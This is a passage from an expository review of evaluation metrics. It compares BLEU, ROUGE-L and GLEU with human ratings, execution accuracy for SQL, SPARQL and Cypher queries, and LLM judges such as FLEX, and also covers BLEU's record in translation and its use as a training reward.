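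*The Inadequacy of Automatic Evaluation Metrics in Question Answering* (Junqueira and Moreira, 2026) found an even weaker relationship. Four models answered 50 questions from Pirá, a Portuguese dataset about the ocean, the Brazilian coast and climate change, and three native speakers rated each of the 200 answers. The models' average correctness ratings were 4.5 to 4.7 out of 5, but their average BLEU scores were only 0.11 to 0.13.

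| Score | Correlation with correctness | Correlation with completeness |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| METEOR | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| LLM judge (GPT-4o) | 0.15 | 0.38 |

None of the overlap scores had a statistically significant correlation with any of the human ratings. The Brazilian model Sabiá-3 received the highest human ratings on all four criteria but the lowest ROUGE-L score. The instructions were to write no more than one short sentence, but Sabiá-3 tended to write longer, more detailed answers. Raters favored the detail, although it lowered the ROUGE-L score. A developer who needs short answers might prefer the ROUGE-L ranking here, but length is easier to measure directly.

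The raters often disagreed (kappa was between 0.13 and 0.50), which limits how closely any score can match their ratings. But the judge's correlation of 0.38 with completeness shows that the completeness ratings contained a pattern that BLEU missed. The judge was a poor guide to correctness. It gave full marks to an answer claiming that the text did not say where a certain oil well was, when the reference named the town.

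### When long answers have a fixed content

The Pirá answers were only a sentence long, so length alone doesn't explain why overlap fails. Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, compared ROUGE-L with human ratings of 2,079 longer answers to three kinds of questions. They did not test BLEU. The table shows the rank correlations with the ratings, which covered correctness and informativeness:

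| Questions | Rated answers | ROUGE-L | LLM judge with detailed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous factual questions (ASQA) | 343 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers (ANTIQUE) | 1,386 | −0.08 | 0.85 |
| Factual questions about Wikipedia pages (WikiEval) | 350 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

For the questions about Wikipedia pages, ROUGE-L matched people's judgments slightly better than the judge did. Xian and colleagues attribute this to the type of question, since WikiEval's questions call for specific facts and ANTIQUE's allow many different answers. Even a long answer about when and where a treaty was signed, and by whom, has to contain certain names and dates, whereas two excellent answers about how to get over a breakup may have no advice in common.

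A correlation of 0.56 could make ROUGE-L useful for sorting such answers, but it does not determine where to set a cut-off. ROUGE-L scores also fell as answers grew longer, as they did for short factual questions.

### More references and better references

Collecting several references can help when a question has many good answers, but people's wording varies so much that it might take a large number. *References Matter* (2025) used three collections of human-written summaries and scored each summary against other people's summaries of the same document. The average ROUGE-L scores were between 0.25 and 0.29, so a typical human summary would fail this comparison at a cut-off of 0.3.

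Studies disagree about how much extra references help. *GRUEN for Evaluating Linguistic Quality of Generated Text* (2020) found that overlap-based scores matched human ratings of simplified texts better when there were more human-written references, but these are usually expensive to collect. Two later papers used language models to write the extra references. *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (2023) reports that scores for translations and summaries then agreed better with human ratings, and that BLEU improved markedly. *Towards Multiple References Era* (2023) found that n-gram scores generally correlated better with human ratings as the number of references grew.

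*BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) found that BLEU with several references ranked English-to-German translation systems no better than BLEU with one. Paraphrased references added few new matches because most of the n-grams they shared with the translations were already in the original references. *References Matter* found that correlations between automatic scores and ratings tended to rise with the number of references, but the scores had little or no correlation with its new ratings of summaries written by language models.

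Extra references raise the BLEU scores of bad answers as well as good ones. In the two Reddit papers, Mistral's average BLEU was 0.007 against a single summary and 0.027, about four times as high, against the best-matching reply. Its answers to the wrong question scored 0.013 against the best-matching reply, about twice what its real answers scored against the summary. This comparison is rough, and the papers may have computed BLEU with different settings.

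When a program keeps an answer's highest score across several references, each additional reference gives the answer another chance to pass. In the June paper, questions had an average of 56 replies but a median of only 14, so some had far more replies than others, and the same cut-off would be more lenient for those questions.

Improving the references can help even without adding more of them. In the botany example, removing the description of the leaf's tip from the reference would raise the correct answer's score. But better references do not always raise scores. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, the paraphrased references shared fewer n-grams with the translations than the standard references did, yet using them produced the best ranking of the systems. A team that improved its references this way but kept its old cut-off would reject more answers.

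Adding references does not prevent false acceptances, as the Lyon answer showed. The answer claiming that air scatters red light more than blue would still score at least 0.80, no matter how many correct explanations a developer added for the sky question.

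## Database queries, where overlap can be checked against execution

Unlike free text, a database query can be checked for correctness by running it. A candidate query counts as correct if it returns the same result as the reference query on the same database. Execution accuracy is the share of candidates that pass this test. Several studies that report both execution accuracy and an overlap score for the same systems found high overlap where almost no query passed, and low overlap where most did. The test can also be wrong. In one sample of 200 queries, SQL experts disagreed with its result on 38.

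Queries are a hard test for overlap scores because a small change to the text can alter the result, while a large one can leave it intact. Replacing `>` with `<` usually changes the result, but reordering the conditions, giving a table a short name (an alias) or replacing a nested query with a join of two tables can leave it unchanged.

### One changed symbol

Suppose a table lists three employees. Ana earns 62,000 in HR, Ben earns 48,000 in HR, and Chloe earns 70,000 in IT. The question is who in HR earns more than 50,000, and the reference query is:

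`SELECT name FROM employees WHERE salary > 50000 AND dept = 'HR'`

This query returns Ana. It has 12 tokens, counting each word, number, symbol and quoted value as one. The table shows how BLEU and the result change when a model writes the query slightly differently.

| Difference from the reference | Result | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU | Cut-off 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two conditions in reverse order | Ana | 12/12 | 8/11 | 5/10 | 2/9 | 0.53 | fail |
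| `employees AS e`, with `e.name`, `e.salary` and `e.dept` | Ana | 9/14 | 4/13 | 1/12 | 0/11 | 0.00 | fail |
| `<` instead of `>` | Ben | 11/12 | 9/11 | 7/10 | 5/9 | 0.73 | pass |
| `OR` instead of `AND` | Ana, Ben, Chloe | 11/12 | 9/11 | 7/10 | 5/9 | 0.73 | pass |
| `'IT'` instead of `'HR'` | Chloe | 11/12 | 10/11 | 9/10 | 8/9 | 0.90 | pass |

The cut-off gives the wrong verdict on all five queries. No other cut-off would separate the correct queries from the incorrect ones, because every incorrect query scores higher than both correct ones. The query with the wrong department scores highest because the error is in its last token.

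Replacing a nested query with a join changes more of the text. These two queries both list the employees whose department is in Oslo, provided that each department code occurs only once in the `departments` table:

`SELECT name FROM employees WHERE dept IN (SELECT code FROM departments WHERE city = 'Oslo')`

`SELECT name FROM employees JOIN departments ON dept = code WHERE city = 'Oslo'`

With the first as the reference, the second scores 0.31.

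Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017) pointed out in *Seq2SQL* that a query for men over 18 returns the same people whichever condition comes first, so a correct query can differ from the reference. Their best model returned the right result for 59.4% of the test questions, but only 48.3% of its queries matched the reference word for word. Nearly one in five of the queries that returned the right result were therefore worded differently, even though each question concerned a single table, which left little room for variation. The researchers also used execution in training, giving the model a reward of +1 for a query with the right result, −1 for one with a wrong result and −2 for an invalid query.

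### BLEU and syntax trees on 16 models

Song, Lothritz and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Text-to-SQL Translation for Financial System Design*, worked with a bank in Luxembourg that wanted its chatbot to answer questions from a database. Data-protection rules restricted running machine-written queries on customer records, so the team looked for a score that would approximate execution accuracy by comparing the queries alone. They tested several scores on 16 models, using 1,034 questions from Spider, a public benchmark whose databases anyone can query.

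One of the paper's own scores compares syntax trees. A program parses each query into a tree, in which a comparison such as `salary > 50000` is a node with the column and the value as its branches. It then finds the fewest node insertions, deletions and renamings needed to turn one tree into the other, and divides that count by the number of nodes in the larger tree. The paper defines the score as this ratio but also gives 1 as the best value, so the score must be 1 minus the ratio.

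Across the 16 models, execution accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 with average tree similarity and 0.68 with average BLEU. A score that compares the queries clause by clause did about as well as tree similarity. Song and colleagues give an example of two queries that count the concerts in each stadium. One spells out the table names and the other uses the aliases `T1` and `T2`. They return identical results, but their BLEU score is 0.257 and their tree similarity is 0.864.

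The averages for six of the models show where BLEU goes wrong:

| Model | Execution accuracy | BLEU | Tree similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESDSQL | 78% | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| DIN-SQL with GPT-4 | 76% | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| PICARD | 65% | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| nsql-6B | 55% | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| StarCoder | 41% | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| CodeGen2 | 26% | 0.26 | 0.37 |

RESDSQL had the highest execution accuracy of all 16 models, yet its BLEU score was lower than that of CodeGen2, which got three quarters of the questions wrong. Nearly all of the mismatch between BLEU and execution accuracy in this study comes from RESDSQL, PICARD and T5, which are older, smaller models that researchers had adapted to writing SQL. In the published averages, the correlation between the two measures is about 0.7 for all 16 models and 0.96 without these three.

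BLEU therefore ranked the other 13 models well. The three exceptions may format their queries differently, although Song and colleagues did not investigate this. If a model wrote the employees query with `select`, `from`, `where` and `and` in lower case, a database would treat it as the same query, but case-sensitive BLEU would give it 0, or 0.15 with 0.1 in place of the zero count.

The mismatch was even greater on 30 questions that the team wrote about bank transactions. PICARD returned the right result for 17 but had an average BLEU of 0.057. A general model called ALPACA got only 9 right but averaged 0.417. If PICARD's average is the mean of its scores on individual queries, at most two queries scored 0.7 or more, so a cut-off of 0.7 would have rejected at least 15 of the 17 correct ones.

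BLEU can also change little when a single system improves. For each Spider question, the researchers had ChatGPT write five rephrasings and kept one if it led PICARD to a better query. Execution accuracy rose from 65% to 80%, partly because they chose the rephrasings by their results. BLEU rose only from 0.25 to 0.27, while tree similarity rose from 0.62 to 0.73.

Tree similarity is clearly the better score for comparing systems, but its correlation of 0.95 also concerns averages, so it does not make tree similarity a good acceptance test for single queries. In a simplified ten-node tree for the employees query, wrongly replacing `>` with `<` renames one node and gives a similarity of 0.90. The correct query with its two conditions swapped again scores lower, at 0.40, because the method counts branch order and the swap takes six edits.

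### SPARQL queries with the right shape and the wrong names

SPARQL is a language for querying graph databases, which store things and the relationships between them. One such database is Wikidata, a collection of facts run by Wikipedia's parent organization. Wikidata identifies everything by a code, such as Q8003 for the film director Sergei Eisenstein and P1040 for "film editor". A query for the films that Eisenstein edited contains both codes, and one wrong digit in his code makes it a query about someone else. The version of this query in *Reducing Hallucinations in Language Model-based SPARQL Query Generation Using Post-Generation Memory Retrieval* (Sharma, Pal and Zouaq, 2025) has 13 tokens when split at spaces. Replacing Eisenstein's code with another person's still gives a BLEU score of 0.76 against the original.

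Sharma and colleagues compared three ways of writing such queries. A model wrote them without help, received a list of likely codes first, or wrote descriptions that a program later replaced with codes. In the hardest version of their main test, each query contained at least one code absent from the training data. The table shows five of the nine systems. A query counts as a "match" if it equals the reference after variable names are standardized and differences in order are ignored. Answer F1 measures the overlap between the answers returned by the model's query and those returned by the reference.

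| System | BLEU | Queries that match | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small alone | 0.70 | 0.16% | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 0.67 | 0.03% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o with a list of codes | 0.64 | 24% | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a list of codes | 0.95 | 81% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with codes added afterwards | 0.94 | 83% | 0.84 |

T5-Small has a higher BLEU score than GPT-4o does when given a list of codes, but less than half its answer F1. T5-Small was trained on about 24,000 queries from the same collection and learned what they look like, but it got all the codes for people, places and other things right in only 3% of cases. GPT-4o was given just 25 examples, so its queries looked less like the references, but it got all those codes right in 83% of cases.

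BLEU separates the two best systems from the rest by a wide margin, but it ranks those two in the wrong order. It does the same on a second, harder set of questions, where the first system has a higher BLEU score than the second (0.459 versus 0.454) but a lower answer F1 (0.35 versus 0.39).

In *Conversational Lexicography*, Sennrich and Ahmadi (2025) found a more extreme case with questions about Wikidata's dictionary data. They trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on questions such as "What is the gender of 'Apfel' in German?" When they tested it on the same types of question, 86% of its queries returned the expected answer and BLEU was 0.92. They then asked questions that needed a different kind of query, such as whether the gender of "Apfel" is feminine. None of its queries worked, but BLEU was still 0.54, above the default cut-off of 0.5 in Microsoft's tools.

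The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Sennrich and Ahmadi let GPT-3.5 Turbo write three queries for each of the new questions instead of one, its pass rate rose from 0.41 to 0.57 and its BLEU score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. They suggest that the model wrote more varied queries, so more of them worked but they looked less like the reference.

### Cypher and the newer graph languages

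Cypher is the query language of Neo4j, a widely used graph database. In *Text2Cypher*, Ozsoy, Besga and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six models on a collection of almost 40,000 questions and queries. They report the gains in both Google's GLEU score and queries whose results match.

| Model | Gain in GLEU | Gain in matching results |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.27 | 0.09 |
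| GPT-4o mini | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Both measures improved for every model, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o's GLEU score rose more than Llama's, but its queries returned almost no more correct results than before. Training on a collection of queries teaches a model their style as well as how to answer the questions, and a model that could already answer many of the questions may mostly learn the style. The comparison is limited because only 2,471 of the 4,833 test questions had a database on which Ozsoy and colleagues could run the queries.

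A developer who compares prompts by overlap alone can also choose the worse one. A model needs a description of the database to write a query. In *Enhancing Text2Cypher with Schema Filtering*, Ozsoy (2025) tested whether a shorter description would work as well. For Qwen2.5-7B, removing the parts unrelated to the question raised GLEU but lowered the share of matching results by about 2%.

More recent models show the same pattern. In *Text2GraphQuery-Bench*, Lyu, Ban and colleagues (2026) ran 2,783 test questions in Cypher and two newer standards, GQL and SQL/PGQ. The table shows the Cypher results for six large models, first without examples in the prompt and then with three.

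| Model | GLEU | Execution accuracy | GLEU, with examples | Execution accuracy, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.639 | 48.0% | 0.629 | 49.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.624 | 51.5% | 0.592 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.610 | 53.8% | 0.583 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.607 | 53.3% | 0.590 | 55.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.603 | 51.2% | 0.579 | 57.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.602 | 52.9% | 0.450 | 50.2% |

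DeepSeek had the highest GLEU and the lowest execution accuracy when the prompt contained no examples. Adding examples lowered GLEU for all six models but raised execution accuracy for five of them. GLEU gives no useful guidance at this level, which matters more than the models' exact order because the gaps between them are small.

GLEU did reflect large failures. SQL/PGQ is so new that, without examples, no model got more than 3% of its queries right, and GLEU was between 0.24 and 0.43. With examples, GLEU rose to between 0.56 and 0.63, but models with nearly the same score could differ widely in execution accuracy. Qwen3.7-Max had a GLEU of 0.609 and an execution accuracy of 21%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash had 0.606 and 51%.

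Lyu and colleagues also measured Jaro-Winkler similarity, which compares the characters of two texts instead of their words. When Qwen3.7-Max wrote SQL/PGQ without examples, its queries averaged a similarity of 0.775, but only 5% were grammatical and none returned the right result. Lyu and colleagues conclude that this kind of similarity reflects writing style and is a weak proxy for correctness.

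### An earlier lesson from program code

Researchers studying general program code had the same debate a few years earlier. In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev et al. (2022) describe BLEU as a common measure for models that write code, although nobody had validated it for that purpose. They cite an earlier study of translation between programming languages in which BLEU's correlation with human judgment was only 0.58.

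In one study, researchers asked developers to rate short Python solutions from five models on a scale from 0 to 4, and compared the ratings with BLEU and five other scores. Score differences of less than 5 points out of 100 did not reliably show which model people would prefer. On a second set, in which the programs describe cards from a computer game and mostly share one structure, a difference of 2 points was enough. BLEU was less suitable than ROUGE-L or ChrF, a score based on runs of characters.

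These results again concern whole models. Evtikhiev and Sokolov chose not to test the scores on single programs because they had about 4.5 ratings for each Python solution, and earlier researchers had called for 15. By then, the developers of OpenAI's Codex had published programming tasks with tests that check whether the generated code works. Evtikhiev and Sokolov considered such tests closer to practical use but expected overlap scores to remain in use alongside them, because someone has to write suitable tests for every new kind of task. This is less of an obstacle for database queries, because running the reference query produces the expected result.

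### When execution gives the wrong verdict

Running two queries shows whether they agree on one set of data. In the employees example, a query with `salary > 60000` also returns Ana, because nobody in HR earns between 50,000 and 60,000. It would fail if HR hired someone at 55,000. BLEU doesn't reveal the error either, since it gives this query 0.73, the same score as the query with `<`. Zhong and colleagues recognized the risk of such chance agreement in 2017, so they also reported how many queries matched the reference exactly.

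*FLEX* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this and two opposite errors with the question "Who has the highest score?" The reference query sorts the students by score and returns the top student's first and last name.

| Candidate | Correct? | Verdict of execution | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only students under 19 | no | accept | The database contains no older students |
| Returns the last name before the first name | yes | reject | The columns are in a different order |
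| Returns everyone with the highest score | yes | reject | Two students are tied, and the reference returns only one |

In the last case, the candidate is better than the reference. An extra column causes a similar false rejection. If someone asks which employee earns the most and the query returns the salary along with the name, most people would accept the answer, but the results don't match the reference's.

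To find out how common these errors are, Kim and colleagues took 200 queries that two systems wrote for BIRD, a benchmark with larger and messier databases than Spider's. Half of the queries returned the same result as the reference. Three people with more than three years of SQL experience judged each query and settled their disagreements by discussion.

| | Same result as the reference | Different result |
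|---|---|---|
| **Experts call the query correct** | 79 | 17 |
| **Experts call the query wrong** | 21 | 83 |

Execution accuracy agreed with the experts on 162 of the 200 queries, a kappa of 0.62. The experts judged whether each query expressed the question correctly, and by that standard about a fifth of the queries that execution accuracy accepted were wrong. All 21 of these false acceptances returned the same answer as the reference on today's data, so the errors would not have affected someone who only wanted that answer. A company that saves such a query and runs it every month could get a wrong answer later.

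These errors also affect most of the comparisons with BLEU, because those comparisons used execution as the standard of correctness. Small differences in execution accuracy, such as those between the six models on Cypher, could partly reflect errors in the execution check. Such errors could not explain the large mismatches with BLEU. For example, RESDSQL's execution accuracy was 52 percentage points higher than CodeGen2's, and mistakes in a fifth of the verdicts are very unlikely to reverse that gap.

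### An LLM judge that checks execution's verdict

FLEX, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, adds an LLM judge after execution. The judge receives the question, a description of the database, any background knowledge supplied with the question, the reference query and the candidate. Its further instructions depend on what happened when the two queries ran:

- If the results were the same, the judge looks for signs of chance agreement, such as a missing or unnecessary condition. It does not see the results, because matching results tended to persuade it that a faulty query was correct.
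- If the results differed, the judge sees both and considers whether the difference is harmless, whether the question has more than one valid reading, and whether the reference is wrong.

With GPT-4o as the judge, FLEX agreed with the experts on 187 of the 200 queries, for a kappa of 0.87. Of its 13 errors, 12 concerned queries whose results matched the reference, so telling correct queries from chance matches remained the harder problem. The researchers compared several versions of the method on the same queries, so the kappa may be slightly too high.

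An LLM judge is not automatically better than execution. Two existing judging methods reached kappas of 0.52 and 0.61 on the same queries, slightly or clearly below execution's 0.62. One of them compared only the two queries and the database description, without the question. The instructions and the information supplied to the judge made the difference in FLEX as well:

| Version of FLEX | Kappa with experts |
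|---|---|
| Full version | 0.87 |
| Judge never sees the results | 0.82 |
| Judge always sees the results | 0.81 |
| Without the question | 0.80 |
| Without the background knowledge | 0.79 |
| Without the detailed criteria | 0.74 |
| Without the reference query | 0.29 |

The judge took less than 20 minutes and about $6 to check the 1,534 queries in BIRD's development set, while people needed about two hours to check 200. When Kim and colleagues applied it to 50 published systems, scores rose by 2.6 percentage points on average. The largest change in rank on Spider was eight places. On BIRD, the SuperSQL system rose from 57% to 64% and from third place to first.

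Most of these corrections were for false rejections. According to the judge's own classification for the ten best systems on BIRD, 58% of the false rejections involved a harmless difference in the form of the output and 55% involved a faulty reference query, with some involving both. Faulty references are a problem for BLEU too, since a candidate that repeats the mistake gets a higher score. On BIRD's hardest questions, false acceptances outnumbered false rejections, so execution accuracy overstated the systems' performance.

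### When comparing the text is still defensible

Queries that differ only in formatting can be compared without running them. A program can put both queries into a standard form by converting keywords to lower case, removing aliases and table prefixes from queries that use only one table, and sorting conditions joined by `AND` alphabetically. The reordered employees query and the one with the alias then become identical to the reference. The query with `<` still differs by one token, and it now scores 0.83 because sorting moves that token closer to the end. The program should therefore accept only exact matches between the standard forms. This avoids false acceptances as long as the rules are sound and the reference is correct. It also rejects some correct queries, such as the one with a join instead of a nested query, so a mismatch should lead to another check.

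When Sharma and colleagues counted matching queries, they renamed the variables and ignored the order of the conditions, which is safe in simple queries. They also ignored the order of the terms within a condition, which can make different queries count as matches. In SPARQL, swapping the two ends of a relationship can turn a query for someone's parents into a query for their children.

Comparing text can also help show how far a wrong query is from the correct one. In *Redefining text-to-SQL metrics by incorporating semantic and structural similarity*, Pinna, Perezhohin and colleagues object that execution accuracy treats a nearly correct query and a hopeless one alike. They propose a weighted average of two similarities, one between numerical representations of the queries and one between the tables the queries return. This score could help a developer find near misses or give a model more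 informative feedback in training. An acceptance test based on it would still need a cut-off, and a query with one wrong condition might score highly on both similarities.

Comparing text is also useful when queries cannot be run, as with the bank's customer records. Tree similarity is a better choice than BLEU for comparing systems in that situation, but the employees example shows that it can misjudge single queries. For live questions, which have no reference query, Arif and Singh propose an LLM check. The model lists what the question asks for (columns, calculations, conditions and groupings), lists what the query does, and compares the two. The check has to assume that every table and column in the query exists, so it cannot detect an invented column. FLEX's low kappa of 0.29 without a reference is another reason for caution, although GPT-4o is a 2024 model and newer ones may do better.

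A team that cannot use its real data can often still run the queries on invented data. Song and colleagues measured execution accuracy for their 30 banking questions on a small transactions database with three tables. Lyu and colleagues had a language model write programs that filled 14 new databases with realistic records. A test database needs the same tables and columns as the real one, but no real customer data. The team can also add records that expose wrong queries whose results would otherwise match by chance, such as two students tied for the highest score or an employee in HR who earns 55,000.

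## The case for overlap scores

An overlap score needs only the answer and a reference text, while an LLM judge has to run a large model on every answer and an execution test needs a database. BLEU also has a long record of ranking translation systems, it has recently worked as a training signal for chat models, and some tasks require particular wording. These are good reasons to keep using overlap scores, but most of them concern comparing answers or systems, not deciding whether to accept a single answer.

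### Cost, repeatability and openness

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) timed BLEU and two reward models, language models trained to predict which answers people prefer. The fastest BLEU program took 0.0008 seconds per example, the smaller reward model 0.039 seconds and the larger one 0.073 seconds. At those speeds, scoring a million answers one at a time would take about 13 minutes with BLEU, 11 hours with the smaller model and 20 hours with the larger one.

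That difference matters in training, where a program may score tens of thousands of answers. It matters much less in an acceptance test with 300 questions, which even the larger reward model would finish in 22 seconds. FLEX showed that LLM judges are also affordable at that scale.

Overlap scores are also repeatable. With fixed settings, BLEU always gives the same score to the same pair of texts, so if a score changes in a nightly test, the answer has changed. An LLM judge can give a different verdict on a second run, or after its provider updates the model. But a repeatable verdict can still be wrong, as when the correct Paris sentence fails a cut-off of 0.7 on every run. A developer can reduce a judge's random errors by running it several times and taking the majority verdict, but rerunning BLEU cannot correct its errors.

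A stronger argument for overlap scores is that anyone can see which pieces of text raised or lowered them, as Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) point out in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, a Microsoft study of translation scores. Scores from trained models are much harder to diagnose, may carry biases from their training data, and support only some languages. Kocmi and colleagues therefore recommend keeping an overlap score as a second check, although they prefer ChrF to BLEU. Trained metrics can also be less reliable on unfamiliar subjects. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) report agreement of 0.78 to 0.83 for translation metrics on chemistry texts, which were new to the metrics, compared with 0.96 for people.

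However, inspecting a BLEU score shows only which strings matched, not whether the sentence makes sense. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn demonstrate this in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* with a clumsy machine translation that begins "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane". It has 18 tokens and scores 0.42 against four references. Ten of its two-token sequences occur in the references. Cutting the sentence wherever a two-token sequence does not match gives 18 − 10 = 8 pieces. Rearranging the pieces leaves every matching n-gram intact, so all 8! = 40,320 orders score at least 0.42, including one that begins "which will he was, when taken". The words "when" and "taken" match nothing in the references, so replacing them with "black" and "helicopters" does not lower the score either.

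An overlap score also lacks a judge model's biases, such as a bias toward long answers. But it favors answers that match the reference's style and length, and in many current projects another language model wrote the reference.

### BLEU's record in translation

To test BLEU in 2002, Papineni and colleagues asked 10 native speakers of English and 10 native speakers of Chinese to rate translations from 1 to 5. Each person rated five translations of each of 50 Chinese sentences. BLEU correlated at 0.99 with the ratings of the English speakers, who judged only readability and fluency, and at 0.96 with those of the Chinese speakers.

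These figures come from only five translators, whose scores were far apart. The three machine systems scored between 0.05 and 0.09, and the two people scored 0.19 and 0.26. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) later showed that outliers can make a metric look more reliable than it is. The smaller differences in the 2002 test were less clear. BLEU's gap between the two human translators was six times its gap between the two best machine systems, but the Chinese-speaking judges found a significant difference only between the machines.

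Callison-Burch and colleagues reported two clear failures of BLEU in 2006. One was in a US evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, where people ranked one of seven entries first and BLEU ranked it sixth. A straight-line fit to BLEU explained 14% of the variation in human ratings of how much meaning the translations preserved (R² = 0.14), but 87% when that entry was excluded.

The entry was unusual because English speakers had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. The other six were fully automatic statistical systems trained on the same texts. In the reference translation of one sentence, Iran boycotted a conference after Jordan's king accused it of "meddling" in Iraq. The edited entry used "will not attend" and "interfering," and the judges gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for meaning. A competing translation had about as many matching n-grams but left out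 the boycott, and it received 3 and 2.

The other failure involved Systran, a translation program based on hand-written rules. Callison-Burch and colleagues compared it with a statistical system they had weakened by using only 1/64 of the training data. The weakened system still had a slightly higher BLEU score, but three judges' ratings of 300 sentences showed that BLEU vastly underestimated Systran's quality.

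"Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research" recommends keeping BLEU for tracking changes to one system, comparing systems that work in similar ways and tuning a system's settings. It advises against using BLEU to compare very different systems. The results for database queries fit this advice, since three older, specialized models accounted for nearly all of the mismatch between BLEU and execution accuracy.

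Reiter's 2018 review classed a correlation between BLEU and human evaluations as high if it was 0.85 or more and medium if it was from 0.70 to 0.85. Most correlations for whole translation systems were medium or high. Correlations were poor for individual translations and for natural language generation, in which a program writes new text instead of translating.

The results also varied widely for nearly identical tasks. In ten annual evaluations of news translation, BLEU's correlation with human rankings ranged from 0.12 to 0.90 for German to English and from −0.43 to 0.83 for English to German. The organizers switched from rank correlation to linear correlation partway through, which may explain some of the variation. A high correlation one year therefore did not guarantee a high one the next. Only one paper in the review compared BLEU scores for whole systems with how well people performed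 a task using the texts, and all of its correlations were low or negative.

### What a gap between two systems means

Kocmi and colleagues had far more data, with 2.3 million human ratings of sentences from 4,380 systems. In 1,717 pairs of systems, people found one significantly better than the other. BLEU gave the better system the higher score in 88% of these pairs. COMET, a score from a neural network trained on human ratings, did so in 96.5%.

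In 203 pairs of systems, the BLEU ranking was the opposite of the human ranking. The median BLEU gap in these pairs was 1.3 points out of 100. Researchers had commonly treated a gap of one or two points as reliable.

BLEU did best when Kocmi and colleagues compared successive versions of Microsoft's own systems, agreeing with human judges on 99.4% of the pairs. When they compared a Microsoft system with an outside one, it agreed on 90.7%. The first figure is probably too high, because Microsoft had sent new versions to human judges only if their BLEU score had improved, so the judges never saw any better version with a lower score. A team that reads only the answers that pass its acceptance test likewise never sees the good answers that the test rejects.

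Larger gaps are more trustworthy, but the gap required is bigger than many researchers assumed. Lo, Knowles and Goutte (2023), in *Beyond Correlation*, estimated how often people would find a significant difference between two systems, given the gap in BLEU:

| Gap in BLEU (points out of 100) | Chance that people find a significant difference |
|---|---|
| 2 | 56% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 10 | 91% |

The required gap also depends on the language. Lo and colleagues found that an 80% chance required a gap of 8.0 points for translations into English, but only 3.6 for a group of languages including Czech, German and Russian. If even the meaning of a score difference varies by language, a fixed score is unlikely to mean the same thing across tasks.

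### A good result for BLEU in 2025

The best recent evidence for overlap scores comes from an annual comparison of translation metrics. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports how well 48 methods matched human ratings. The table shows averages over 14 language pairs. The "whole systems" column measures how well each method agreed with people about which of two systems is better, taking statistical confidence into account. The "single texts" column shows how often each method agreed with people about which of two translations of the same text was better, or that they were tied.

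| Method | Receives a reference? | Whole systems | Single texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| ChrF | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| TASER (uses OpenAI's o3) | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER (uses OpenAI's o3) | no | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 as judge | no | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| Model that receives only the translation | no | 0.572 | 0.494 |

LLM judges were better than BLEU at comparing whole systems, but BLEU beat GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 on single texts, which reverses the usual pattern. One reason may be that the two judges had no reference translation. When TASER, a judging method based on a reasoning model, was given a reference, its single-text score rose from 0.499 to 0.549, slightly above BLEU's.

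BLEU's 0.543 is also less impressive next to the last row. A model that receives only the translation cannot check it against the original, but it still reached 0.494 by recognizing badly written text. The organizers had chosen long, difficult passages and a wider range of languages than before. Lavie and colleagues call the simpler metrics' success surprising and say it needs further analysis.

### BLEU as a training signal

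BLEUBERI makes the most surprising case for BLEU because it concerns the open-ended requests people send to chatbots. Chang and colleagues took 889 requests from Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two models' answers. They left out ties. The requests had no reference answers, so they had strong language models write some. They then checked how often users had preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score.

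| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Always choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU with five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

BLEU was nearly as accurate as both reward models, although it still scored the wrong answer higher in about a quarter of the pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model.) Combining single-reference BLEU with a reward model worked better than using either alone.

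Reference quality made a large difference. With a single reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, agreement was above 72%. With one by a very small Qwen model, agreement fell to 60.9%, worse than always choosing the longer answer. References by Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only 69.5%, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the answers. BLEU also did poorly on math and reasoning, where equivalent expressions can look very different.

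The researchers then used BLEU to train three small models. They collected 50,000 requests with reference answers and selected the 5,000 on which a model's own answers had the lowest BLEU scores. During training, the model wrote eight answers to each request, and the program reinforced those with higher scores. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies with the smaller reward model, with random rewards, or by imitating the reference answers directly. The table shows the average score on four tests of following instructions, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge:

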